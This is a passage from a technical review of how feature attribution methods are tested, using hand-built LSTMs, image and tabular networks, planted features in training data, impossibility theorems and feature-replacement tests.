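The counter network has seven counters. Four of them count the as, bs, cs and ds. The other three count the bs that follow an a, the cs that follow a b or d, and the ds that follow a c. The input gate of the fifth counter, which looks for ab, depends on the number of as so far:

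$$i_5^{(t)} = \sigma\left(2m\,h_1^{(t-1)} - m\right)$$

If no *a* has appeared, $h_1$ is 0 and the gate is shut. Each letter adds $v = \tanh(0.7) \approx 0.60$ to its counter. In the string *aacb*, the two *a*'s bring the first counter to 1.21. The *c* raises only the third counter because no *b* or *d* has come before it. The fifth gate is open when the network reads the *b*, so the fifth counter rises to 0.60. The score for True is $\tanh(0.60) = 0.54$, twice the fixed score of 0.27 for False.

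The automaton network simulates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads letters. It has one hidden unit for each combination of state and letter, and only one is active at a time. The forget gate stays shut, so the cell state is erased at every step. The previous hidden state controls the input gates, which let through only the correct next state.

The table gives the maps for aacb. Hao shows the maps as colours, so the numbers for the counter network are calculated from its published weights.

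| Method | Counter network (a, a, c, b) | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0, 0, 0, 0.31 | only b |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13, 0.13, 0, 0.27 | no clear pattern |
| Occlusion | 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.54 | second a, c and b |
| LRP | 0, 0, 0, 0.54 | only b |

LRP missed the letter *a* in both networks because *a* affects the answer only by opening a gate, and LRP assigns no relevance to gates. The plain gradient gave a nonzero score only to the last letter of the string in the automaton network, and in the counter network it mostly gave higher scores to letters near the end.

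Occlusion can give very different maps for two networks that agree on every string because it also runs them on vectors of zeros, which are not letters. In the counter network, a vector of zeros leaves every counter unchanged, so the effect is the same as deleting the letter. In the automaton network, it wipes the hidden state and returns the automaton to its starting state. Blanking the c in aacb therefore also erases the effect of both a's, and only the final b determines the output. The answer changes to False, and the c gets a high score although it has nothing to do with the answer.

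The occlusion score correctly describes how the automaton network responds to a vector of zeros, and is misleading only if read as the effect of the letter. Deleting the letter and closing the gap would have avoided this problem and changed both networks' answers in the same way. Gradients and integrated gradients also depend on input vectors that lie between those for letters, where the two networks can differ by any amount.

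### Which map should one expect?

Hao expected a letter to get a non-zero score exactly when it belongs to one of the four subsequences. For "aacb", those letters are both a's and the b. But the a's are redundant, like the two inputs of the saturating function in the introduction. Removing one of them lowers the score for True by less than 0.01, and that drop is its occlusion score. In "acb", which has only one a, occlusion gives the a almost the same high score as the b. The mismatch with the expected map for "aacb" therefore doesn't show that occlusion failed.

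Gradient times input gives the same zeros for a different reason. With two a's, $h_1$ is 0.84 and the argument of the gate's sigmoid is about 34, where the slope is practically zero. With one a, $h_1$ is 0.54 and the argument is only 4, so some slope remains and the a in acb scores 0.24. The method happens to agree with occlusion on these two strings, but its scores depend on the gate's slope, not on whether there is a spare a.

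### A stack of brackets

In the bracket task, the network reads a prefix such as "([(" and predicts which closing bracket must come next, or None if nothing is open. Hao's fourth LSTM stores the unclosed brackets in a stack, with +1 for a round bracket and −1 for a square one. One cell holds the top item, other cells hold the items below it, and more cells record the height of the stack.

When a closing bracket arrives, the network moves the next item to the top by taking the sign of a weighted sum of the items below, with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on from the bottom. For example, if the items below the top are a round bracket ($+1$) and then a square one ($-1$), the sum is $1 - 2 = -1$ before the hidden state's constant scaling, so the square bracket becomes the new top. Each weight is larger than all those below it combined, so the highest item in the sum always determines the sign.

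The network multiplies this sum by a large constant before applying tanh, which saturates it completely. Hao reports that the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients were all zero everywhere. LRP highlighted the matching bracket whenever there was one. If more letters followed the matching bracket, LRP also gave smaller scores to the other open brackets, reflecting their smaller weights in the sum. Occlusion found the matching bracket only sometimes.

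For the plain gradient, zero is the correct derivative, but it is useless here because swapping the matching bracket for the other kind would change the prediction. For integrated gradients, the scores cannot all be zero, because completeness requires them to add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, which is about 0.76 for the class of the correct closing bracket. The output probably changes only within very narrow stretches of the path from the baseline, and a sum over evenly spaced points missed them. Comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output would have revealed the error.

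### Saturation and the choice of scale

To study saturation more closely, Hao varied $u$ in the counter network and applied the gradient methods to the string accb. The True scores in the table come from the paper, and the other columns follow from the network's formulas.

| $u$ | True score | False score | Gradient times input, a | Gradient times input, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.151 | 0.245 | 3.46 | 0.12 |
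| 0.7 | 0.533 | 0.270 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.581 | 0.291 | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.321 | 0.000 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.381 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The network with $u = 0.6$ misclassifies accb, although Hao describes all these networks as identical classifiers. The string contains ab as a subsequence, but the network scores False higher than True. A single a must raise $h_1$ above 0.5 to open the gate, and at $u = 0.6$ it raises $h_1$ only to 0.49.

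The main experiments used $u = 0.7$, just above that limit. At this setting the gate is not quite saturated, so gradient times input still detects the a. At $u = 0.8$ the network gives the same answers and almost the same output, but the score of the a is sixty times smaller. Gradient times input therefore depended on a lucky choice of scale for its good maps on strings with a single a.

Hao also found that integrated gradients gave visibly different maps at $u = 8$, 16 and 64, although $v$ is practically 1 in all three networks. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the method gives identical scores for networks that compute identical functions. Hao concluded that this guarantee means little in practice, since nearly identical networks can get different maps.

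The differences almost certainly have another cause, which is error in approximating the integral. The letters act only through $\tanh(u x)$, so the exact integral depends on $u$ only through $v$, and the exact scores of the three networks would agree to several decimal places. At $u = 64$, the output changes almost entirely in the first few hundredths of the path, where an evenly spaced sum has very few points. This error is a practical risk for anyone who uses integrated gradients on a steep network, but more steps near the baseline would fix it.

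### Deleting letters until the answer changes

A deletion test avoids some of the argument about expected maps. Hao took 100 random strings that contained at least one of the four subsequences, deleted the letter with the highest score, computed a new map, and repeated this until none of the subsequences remained. Deleting a letter always leaves a valid string, so the networks never received an off-distribution input. The table gives the average share of each string that was deleted, and lower is better.

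| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |

Random deletion required removing 96.1% of the string, and the best possible order required removing 42.7%. Integrated gradients came close to the optimum on the counter network but was hardly better than random deletion on the automaton network. Both networks had the same task, the same strings and perfect accuracy, so these can't explain the difference.

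Occlusion was the only method that clearly beat chance on the automaton network, even though its maps for that network highlight letters that play no part in the answer. So a method can produce a useful order for deleting letters without giving each letter a sensible score.

### Hand-set networks for images and tables

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to image classifiers in *AttributionLab*. They first showed why designing the data is not enough. They trained a network on images with informative objects at the centre and the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre.

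Their main hand-set network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. To detect a colour, it computes

$$C(r, g, b) = \max\left(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\right)$$

where each $I$ is 1 if that channel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the detected pixels. Every coloured pixel therefore matters equally, either for the target colour or against it. The test compares each map with this known answer, and a method passes if its combined score for precision and recall is at least 0.5.

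Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the image's true background, a very dark grey (20 in each channel), but failed when it was pure black, the usual default. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with ideas from game theory, found the relevant pixels but often gave opposite signs to pixels that had the same effect. LIME, which scores whole regions of an image, passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into regions.

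Zhang and colleagues also gave their network a deliberate flaw that resembles the automaton network's trouble with zeros. When a pixel has a colour the network wasn't designed for, extra channels with random connections switch on and disturb the count. They ranked the attribution methods using common tests that insert or delete pixels, then compared those rankings with the ranking based on the known answer. With the flaw, the rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02 for the insertion test and from 0.61 to 0.47 for the deletion test.

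*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) offers a collection of small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. One of these tests exposed a fault in the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used library. The test network has some inputs that add equally to every class and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should assign them zero attribution, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the wrong kind of output. With the step in the right place, the error was zero.

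Another test covers inputs for which zero is a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of 0. Gradient times input always gives a zero input a score of zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the input. Its average squared error on the hand-set network was 11.9, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had no error.

### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data, which allows a direct comparison. In the conflicting-features task, one input can cancel the effect of another. The table shows the average squared error of the scores.

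| Method | Hand-set network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |

Shapley value sampling averages the effect of adding a feature to many different combinations of the others. It did much better than integrated gradients on the hand-set network and slightly worse on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the hand-set network drives a hidden unit into its flat region, where the gradient is zero, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many units that are rarely all in their flat regions at once. The gradient methods did better on the trained networks even though those networks were less accurate on this task, which should have made every method look worse.

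The main objection to Hao's results is that trained LSTMs rarely have gates close to 0 or 1. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) supports this objection. It examined the gates of an ordinary LSTM trained to translate German into English and found their values spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Getting them close to 0 or 1 required a special training method.

Other evidence is more mixed. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) found several forget gates in trained LSTMs that were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells stored information nearly perfectly, as counters like Hao's require. But it found none that stayed below 0.1, whereas every forget gate in the automaton network does. Gates in the first layer were rarely near either extreme.

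Even the saturated gates in that study are much less saturated than a gate at $\sigma(50)$. A sigmoid gate at 0.9 has a slope of 0.09, which lets a gradient pass through, while one at $\sigma(50)$ has a slope of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, which blocks it.

*On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) describes an LSTM with fully saturated gates as resembling a counter machine, and Hao cites earlier experiments in which trained LSTMs learned to count in their cell states. The results for the counter networks are therefore more likely than those for the automaton network to apply to trained LSTMs.

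Transformer researchers have run into the same problem. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a program that turns human-readable code into transformer weights to test interpretability tools. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object that most of the weights in such a network are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a trained one.

They instead train a network to follow a known design. During training, they replace the activity of one component with its activity on a different input. The output should change as the design predicts if the component has a role in the design, and stay the same otherwise. They then deleted the components that a circuit-finding method had classified as irrelevant and measured the effect on accuracy. The networks trained this way behaved more like ordinary ones than the compiled networks did. They tested internal components rather than input features,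 but the same training could in principle give an LSTM a known computation without extreme weights.

Results from networks trained in the ordinary way on an artificial task may not transfer either. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small LSTMs to perfect accuracy on formal languages and tested methods that score pairs of inputs. They found that a method's success on these languages may not predict its success on a large language model, which they call the attribution generalisation problem.

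The usual reply is that failing a simple test counts for more than passing one. Zhang and colleagues formally define a method as faithful for a class of networks only if its faithfulness score reaches a threshold on every network in the class. Under this definition, a single failure refutes the claim that a method is faithful, but no number of passes can prove it.

That is logically correct, but most users only need to know whether a method works on their own network, and for that the cause of a failure matters more than the failure itself. LRP ignores gates because of its rules, so it could fail on any LSTM that uses gates to store or combine information. The vanishing gradients at $m = 50$ depend on how saturated the network is, which users can measure in their own. Integrated gradients probably produced blank maps because the sum was too coarse, which is easy to check in any network.

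### Impossibility theorems

Some failures don't depend on how the network was built. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) studies methods that are complete and linear. Completeness here allows an average over several baselines. Linearity means that whenever the network is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

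The theorem is about a user who sees a feature's score and wants to know how the output responds to changes in that feature near the current input. The user might be asking whether raising the feature raises the output. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed rates of getting it right in each of the two possible cases. Then for any way of deciding from the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

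Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

A single feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider three functions:

- $f(x) = x$, which is rising at 1
- $f(x) = \min(2x, 1)$, which is flat around 1 on the left and stays at 1 beyond it
- $f(x) = \min(3x, 2 - x)$, which is falling at 1

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. The score measures the total change from the baseline to the input, not how the function behaves near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any score and any local behaviour, with any number of features.

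The theorem applies only if the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible networks must also include functions that bend like the ones above, which rules out linear models but not ordinary neural networks. Finally, the theorem is about guarantees that hold for every network in the class, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead for most networks, or for any particular one.

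The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the good result of integrated gradients on Hao's counter network. The question there was the effect of removing a letter. In that network, a missing letter has the same effect as the zero baseline, so the scores were used for a comparison much closer to the one they measure. The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, while each entry of a letter's vector is 0 or 1.

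The theorem does not cover the plain gradient or occlusion. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can use the gradient to determine whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. This guarantee does not extend to larger changes, as the bracket network shows.

Worst cases might be rare, so they also tested ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets. They used the attribution methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. None of these networks was recurrent, but all were trained in the ordinary way, so the weakness is not limited to constructed examples.

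*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about strongly correlated features. Equally good models can depend on different ones, so no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is a problem for anyone who retrains a network and expects the same ranking, but not for a test on one network with fixed weights.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the network directly. If its output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, a user can try $n$ random values of a feature within a distance $\delta$ and see whether the output ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with a probability of at least

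$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the network give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

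## Training data that force a network to use a chosen feature

A network with hand-set weights performs a known computation, but it may be unlike any network that training produces. A designer can instead train a network in the ordinary way, on data where high accuracy is impossible without a feature the designer has planted. If the network reaches high accuracy, it must use that feature. Jumelet and Zuidema call such networks grey boxes, because the designer knows that they use the planted feature but not how they compute the answer.

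### The accuracy argument

Let $p^*$ be the highest accuracy any classifier can reach without the planted feature, and let $p$ be the network's accuracy. If $p > p^*$, the network uses the feature on at least some inputs.

A short calculation shows on how many. On some inputs, the network would give the same answer whatever value the planted feature had. There it can do no better than a classifier that never receives the feature, so it is right at most a share $p^*$ of the time. On the other inputs, a share $q$ of the total, it could always be right. Therefore

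$$p \le q + (1 - q)\,p^*, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \ge \frac{p - p^*}{1 - p^*}$$

Suppose a network could reach at most 70% accuracy using all the other features, but it reaches 95%. Then $q$, the fraction of inputs on which it used the planted feature, is at least $0.25 / 0.30 \approx 0.83$.

This assumes that the 70% limit applies equally to every input, as it does if the designer flips 30% of the labels at random. If 70% is only an average, the guarantee is weaker. For example, the other features might fully determine the labels of 40% of the inputs and carry no information about the rest, so a network that guessed on the rest would get half of them right. A network could then reach 95% by using the planted feature on only 500 of 1,000 inputs. This is the minimum with two classes, because the network needs 250 more correct answers than the 700 it could get without the feature, and a guess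 is already right half the time, so each use of the feature adds at most half a correct answer on average.

The network "used" the feature if some other value of the feature would change its answer, so a particular replacement may not change all of those answers. Giving the planted feature the same value in every input must reduce accuracy to 70% or less, which means at least 250 answers in 1,000 must change under either assumption.

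A network that ignores the feature could still beat the limit by luck on a small test set. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, bound the probability of this for $N$ test inputs:

$$\Pr(\text{accuracy} \ge p) \le \sum_{n = \lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1 - p^*)^{N-n}$$

With limits of 70% and 95% as before, the bound is 7.6% for 20 test inputs and about 4 in ten billion for 100.

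### Random labels and planted marks

Zhou and colleagues imagine a network that detects cancer in X-ray images, some of which come from a specialised cancer centre that prints a timestamp on them. The network may learn to use the timestamp, but it may also rely entirely on signs of disease. Even a perfect match between timestamp and label wouldn't settle which. They therefore alter the data in two steps:

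1. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. With two classes, the original image now allows an accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1 - r)$.
2. Add a mark that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every positive image. A network can now reach 100%, but only by using the mark.

A network may also use the absence of a mark. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network can classify an image as negative whenever the top edge is empty. A faithful map of a negative image would highlight that empty edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the correct region every area that any of the marks could have changed.

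They trained 100 convolutional networks on pairs of easily confused bird species. The labels were completely random ($r = 0.5$), and the mark was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so by the inequality above these networks used the mark on at least 90% of inputs. Replacing the rest of the picture with the rest of another picture from the same class could change at most 10% of their answers, because if two such pictures get different answers, one of the answers is wrong.

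Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the total absolute attribution fell in the correct region, and expected nearly all of it to fall there. SHAP did best, with 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. A preprint with the same title, by Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), reports the results for each type of mark. SHAP put 82% of its attribution on watermarks, but only 47% on blurred regions that covered 36% of the image. LIME scored lowest, averaging 49%.

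Expecting nearly 100% is strict. Each image has about 50,000 pixels, so tiny scores outside the region can add up to a large share even if the highest scores all lie inside it. Still, 47% is hardly better than random for a region of that size. SHAP was also better at finding conspicuous marks than faint ones, although a developer is most likely to need help with the faint ones.

In another 120 runs, they varied $r$ so that the original image regained some of its predictive value. For a nearly perfect classifier, the planted feature's Shapley share of the accuracy must be at least $1.5 - r$, or 80% when $r = 0.7$. SHAP attributions declined as expected for watermarks but not for the other marks. This comparison is looser than the one with random labels, because the bound applies to shares of accuracy over a test set, while SHAP divides up the output for one image.

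### Attention in a recurrent classifier

Zhou and colleagues' text experiments are closer to the sequence tasks in the earlier sections. They took 12,000 beer reviews, gave them random labels, and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. Their classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. An attention layer assigned a weight to the hidden state at each word and passed the weighted sum to the output. People often treat these weights as attribution scores.

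They also made two harder versions of the data. In each, the articles matched the label in only one half of the review. The articles in the other half were decoys, randomly set to all "a" or all "the". The table gives averages and standard deviations over 11 training runs, all with accuracy above 97%.

| Articles that match the label | Attention on them | Their share of words | Attention on decoys | Decoys' share of words |
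|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% ± 2.4 | 7.9% | none present | none present |
| First half | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 4.1% | 5.9% ± 4.0 | 3.8% |
| Second half | 12.0% ± 8.4 | 3.8% | 12.6% ± 9.3 | 4.1% |

The labels were random, so the classifier could reach 97% only by using the matching articles. When every article matched the label, the articles' share of the attention was little more than their share of the words. In the harder versions, the matching articles averaged three to four times their share, but this varied widely between training runs. More than three quarters of the attention still went to words that were not articles, and in the last row the decoys got slightly more than the matching articles. The architecture probably explains much of this. Each hidden state combines a word with its context from both directions, so the state at "hops" can encode that "the" came just before it. The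 attention weights may correctly show which hidden states the classifier uses but be a poor guide to which words matter.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one component selects words and passes only those to a classifier. Without decoys, these models selected the articles almost perfectly, apart from one that tended to pick the first few words of each review. With decoys, they still selected almost only articles, but one of the two designs often included decoys and missed articles that matched the label. The classifier could use only the selected words, and it may have ignored many of them.

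Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to interpret a real network. The developer trains networks that must use a known feature, then checks whether the method finds it.

### Planted words

Bastings and colleagues kept the original task alongside the planted one. They added made-up words to the vocabulary and mixed ordinary labelled texts with artificial ones, in which the made-up words determined the label. They tested three kinds of shortcut:

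- **Single word:** one indicator word means class 0, another means class 1.
- **Word in context:** the indicator counts only if a third made-up word also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both indicators appear, and their order determines the class.

They trained bidirectional LSTMs and BERT, a Transformer language model, on two sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. To check that the networks relied on the planted words, they used test sets made up only of artificial texts. These networks each classified at least 99.7% of the texts correctly, while networks trained only on the original data performed at chance. The label was independent of the surrounding text, so $p^*$ was 50%, and the networks must have used the planted words on at least 99.4% of the test texts.

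Precision is the share of planted words that a method ranks first for the single-word shortcut, or in the top two for the other shortcuts. The table shows precision for the short movie reviews, which average 20 words.

| Method | LSTM: single, context, order | BERT: single, context, order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 |
| Gradient ($L_2$ norm) | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 |
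| Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts) | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 |

For the LSTM, all four methods nearly always found a single-word shortcut here, but none always found both words of a two-word shortcut. The plain gradient was the worst method for the LSTM's two-word shortcuts but the best for BERT. Small details mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient over a word's vector, instead of taking its norm, lowered the LSTM's single-word precision from 0.95 to 0.28. On reviews ten times as long, gradient times input had a precision of 0.35 for the word in context, and a reader would have had to go an average of 212 places down the ranking to find both words.

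The gradient's precision of about 0.5 on two-word shortcuts could mean that the gradient missed one of the words or that the LSTM hardly used one of them. High accuracy on the artificial texts doesn't show which. In the context version, every artificial text contains the context word, so an LSTM that ignored it would still answer correctly. In the ordered pair, Bastings and colleagues note that the first indicator is enough to determine the label. They tried to discourage the LSTM from relying on only one of the two words by inserting single indicators into ordinary training texts without changing the labels, but the artificial test set can't show whether this worked.

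LIME masks words and records the output. With a precision of 0.84, it must have ranked both words at the top in at least 68% of the context texts, so the LSTM probably did use both and the gradient missed one. A more direct test would be to remove the context word and check whether the answer changes.

### Rules between symbols, and an unintended shortcut

Jumelet and Zuidema built their training data around relations between symbols instead of particular words. Under their identity rule, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same. The remaining symbols are random. They made invalid strings by changing one of the first two symbols. Neither symbol is informative by itself, so a network without access to both can only guess. Perfect accuracy therefore shows that the network compares them. Bastings and colleagues' accuracies could not show that a network compared the members of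 a pair.

The other language consists of properly nested round and square brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small LSTMs to 100% accuracy on each language and tested methods that score pairs of symbols. For every symbol, they checked how high each method ranked its true partner, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random scores give about 0.5.

| Method | Identity: zero baseline | Identity: valid strings as baseline | Brackets: zero baseline | Brackets: other bracket type as baseline |
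|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Group ablation replaces both symbols at once, and the Shapley interaction index averages their joint effect over many combinations of the other symbols. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first. Archipelago measures the effect of keeping only a group of symbols, and it reached 1.00 on the identity rule when the baseline strings were invalid. No method gave perfect results with a baseline of zeros.

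Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by using the grammatical rules, which is true of the identity rule but not of the brackets. They made each invalid string by changing a single bracket into one of the other three, which always leaves at least one type with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every string correctly by counting the brackets of each type, without tracking which bracket closes which. Such a network would wrongly accept "([)]", but no string like this appears in the data.

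The scores suggest that the LSTM learned more than counting. Replacing one bracket of a matched pair with the other type breaks the string, and replacing both repairs it. If the network only counted, replacing an opening bracket and any closing bracket of the same type would work equally well. In "()()", the first bracket would pair with the last as well as with the second, its real partner. Group ablation would then be very unlikely to rank the real partner first every time, as it did.

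The zero baseline gave some of the best results on a language model that judged whether English sentences were acceptable, scoring 0.70 with group ablation and 0.75 with the Shapley interaction index. These scores measured how well the attributions matched each word's grammatical parent, but nobody had shown that the model used that parent.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built an image counterpart called SMERF, which uses pictures of a letter and two boxes. They verified each network's rule on sets of pictures that differed in one object. The ten methods they tested did reasonably well on average when the rule involved one object, but none passed when it involved several.

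### Redundant features and partial use

If the original features remain informative, a network can reach high accuracy without using the planted one. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the class perfectly. They found that a network could classify well from the background alone and concluded that correct attribution maps should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate when shown the background alone, the animal alone or both. Assigning labels at random prevents the network from relying on the original features, because they no longer predict the label.

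Such training data don't prevent redundancy within the planted pattern. Every article in the altered beer reviews indicates the label, so a network needs only one of them. The three-element task has the same weakness. Accuracy without any informative element is 50%, so a network that scores 98.94% must use at least one. But with a noise variance of 0.2, the first two elements alone allow 99.92%, and all three allow 99.995%. Only an accuracy above 99.92% would prove that a network used the third element, and measuring such a small difference would take thousands of test sequences. If the standard deviation is 0.2, as the published errors suggest, accuracy could never show in practice that a network used the third element.

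To force a network to use every element, a designer has to make each one necessary. The identity rule does this, as does a label that depends on the parity of several planted bits, because leaving out any bit reduces accuracy to 50%. Such rules are harder to learn, and an average causal effect would miss them entirely, as the parity example showed.

### Does one ground truth fit every network?

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) objects to any standard that stays the same when the model changes. Two models can agree on nearly all predictions but have different decision boundaries, where the answer switches from one class to another. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed ground truth then rewards the same map for both models and hides the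 difference that an explanation ought to reveal. Networks A and C from the introduction are such a pair. Both classify every case correctly and share a mask, but only C uses $x_2$.

Their worked example is less convincing. It takes the weights of a linear model, 0.7 and 0.3, as the ground truth. A map gets the same rating on six common measures of agreement if the weights are instead 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98. But in this example the ground truth does change with the model. The ratings stay the same because the six measures compare only ranks and signs. A measure that compared sizes would detect the change.

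Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that needs no ground truth. It checks how well the features that a map ranks highest predict the model's output, using the most similar cases in the data. They tried it on models that discriminated by sex or race but were built to behave differently on artificial inputs to fool LIME and SHAP. AXE rated the correct explanation above the false ones in all ten comparisons. Two measures that alter the inputs did so in seven and three of the ten.

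However, AXE measures whether a feature is associated with the network's output, not whether the network uses it. If two features always agree and the network uses only one of them, both predict the output perfectly, so AXE gives a perfect score to a map that highlights the unused feature.

The objection applies to masks that nobody has checked. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, places six kinds of geometric shape on busy backgrounds and assumes that the network's decision depends on the regions in the mask. An accuracy bound can support part of this assumption. If the background is independent of the shape, every network that beats chance must use the shape, wherever its decision boundary lies. But one corner may be enough to recognise a triangle, so the bound doesn't justify penalising a map for leaving out the rest. The bound also doesn't guarantee anything about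 the sizes of the scores.

Direct intervention can recover some of this detail. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take as their standard only the features that influence the given model. They remove one component $S_j$ of an artificial input at a time and use the change in output as its true importance:

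$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

They design the data so that an input with a missing part is still an ordinary input. The resulting standard is specific to the network being tested, which answers Rawal and colleagues' objection. But this standard is also the formula for occlusion, so the test favours methods that work in the same way. For the saturating function at $(1, 1)$, the standard would give both inputs a true importance of zero.

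## Replacing features to test whether the network uses them

High accuracy can prove that a network uses at least one of several planted features, but when the features are redundant it doesn't show which. To find out, researchers overwrite a feature, run the network again and see whether the output changes. The result depends heavily on the replacement value and on how many features they replace together. A poor choice of either can make a feature the network relies on look unused.

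### The procedure

For a set $S$ of one or more features, the imputation test goes as follows:

1. Choose a distribution for the replacement values.
2. Run the network on $N$ test sequences and record the predicted classes.
3. In each sequence, overwrite the features in $S$ with a draw from that distribution, leave everything else as it was, and run the network again.
4. Compute the share of predictions that changed:

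$$\hat q_S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_n) \neq \hat y(x_n^{S})\right]$$

5. Repeat with other sets, including sets of several features.

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $x_n^S$ is the altered sequence.

Comparing accuracy before and after the replacement is less informative than counting changed predictions, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If a replacement makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, 100 predictions have changed but the accuracy is the same. However, the count misses responses that don't change the predicted class, even clear ones such as an output falling from 0.99 to 0.60, so the average change in the output is worth recording too.

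A single changed prediction proves that the network uses something in $S$. If none of $N$ predictions changes, however, the true rate of changed predictions could still be as high as about $3/N$ (with 95% confidence), and this limit applies only to the replacement distribution used in the test.

### Which value to put in

Zero is the easiest replacement, but it may not be a neutral input. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, point out that a classifier can learn to associate zero with one class. Setting an important value to zero may then strengthen the original prediction. Suppose a network predicts class 1 when the first element is above 0.5 and class 0 otherwise. Setting that element to zero changes every prediction of class 1 but no prediction of class 0, although the network relies on the element equally for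 both.

Baer and colleagues looked for such differences between classes in two kinds of convolutional classifier on four standard time-series datasets. Several replacement methods produced them, and the methods that worked best overall often had the largest differences. They also cite an earlier comparison of 16 replacement methods in which, for most datasets, no method changed the predicted class of more than 60% of the series. Counting the changes separately for each class takes no extra runs and would expose the problem.

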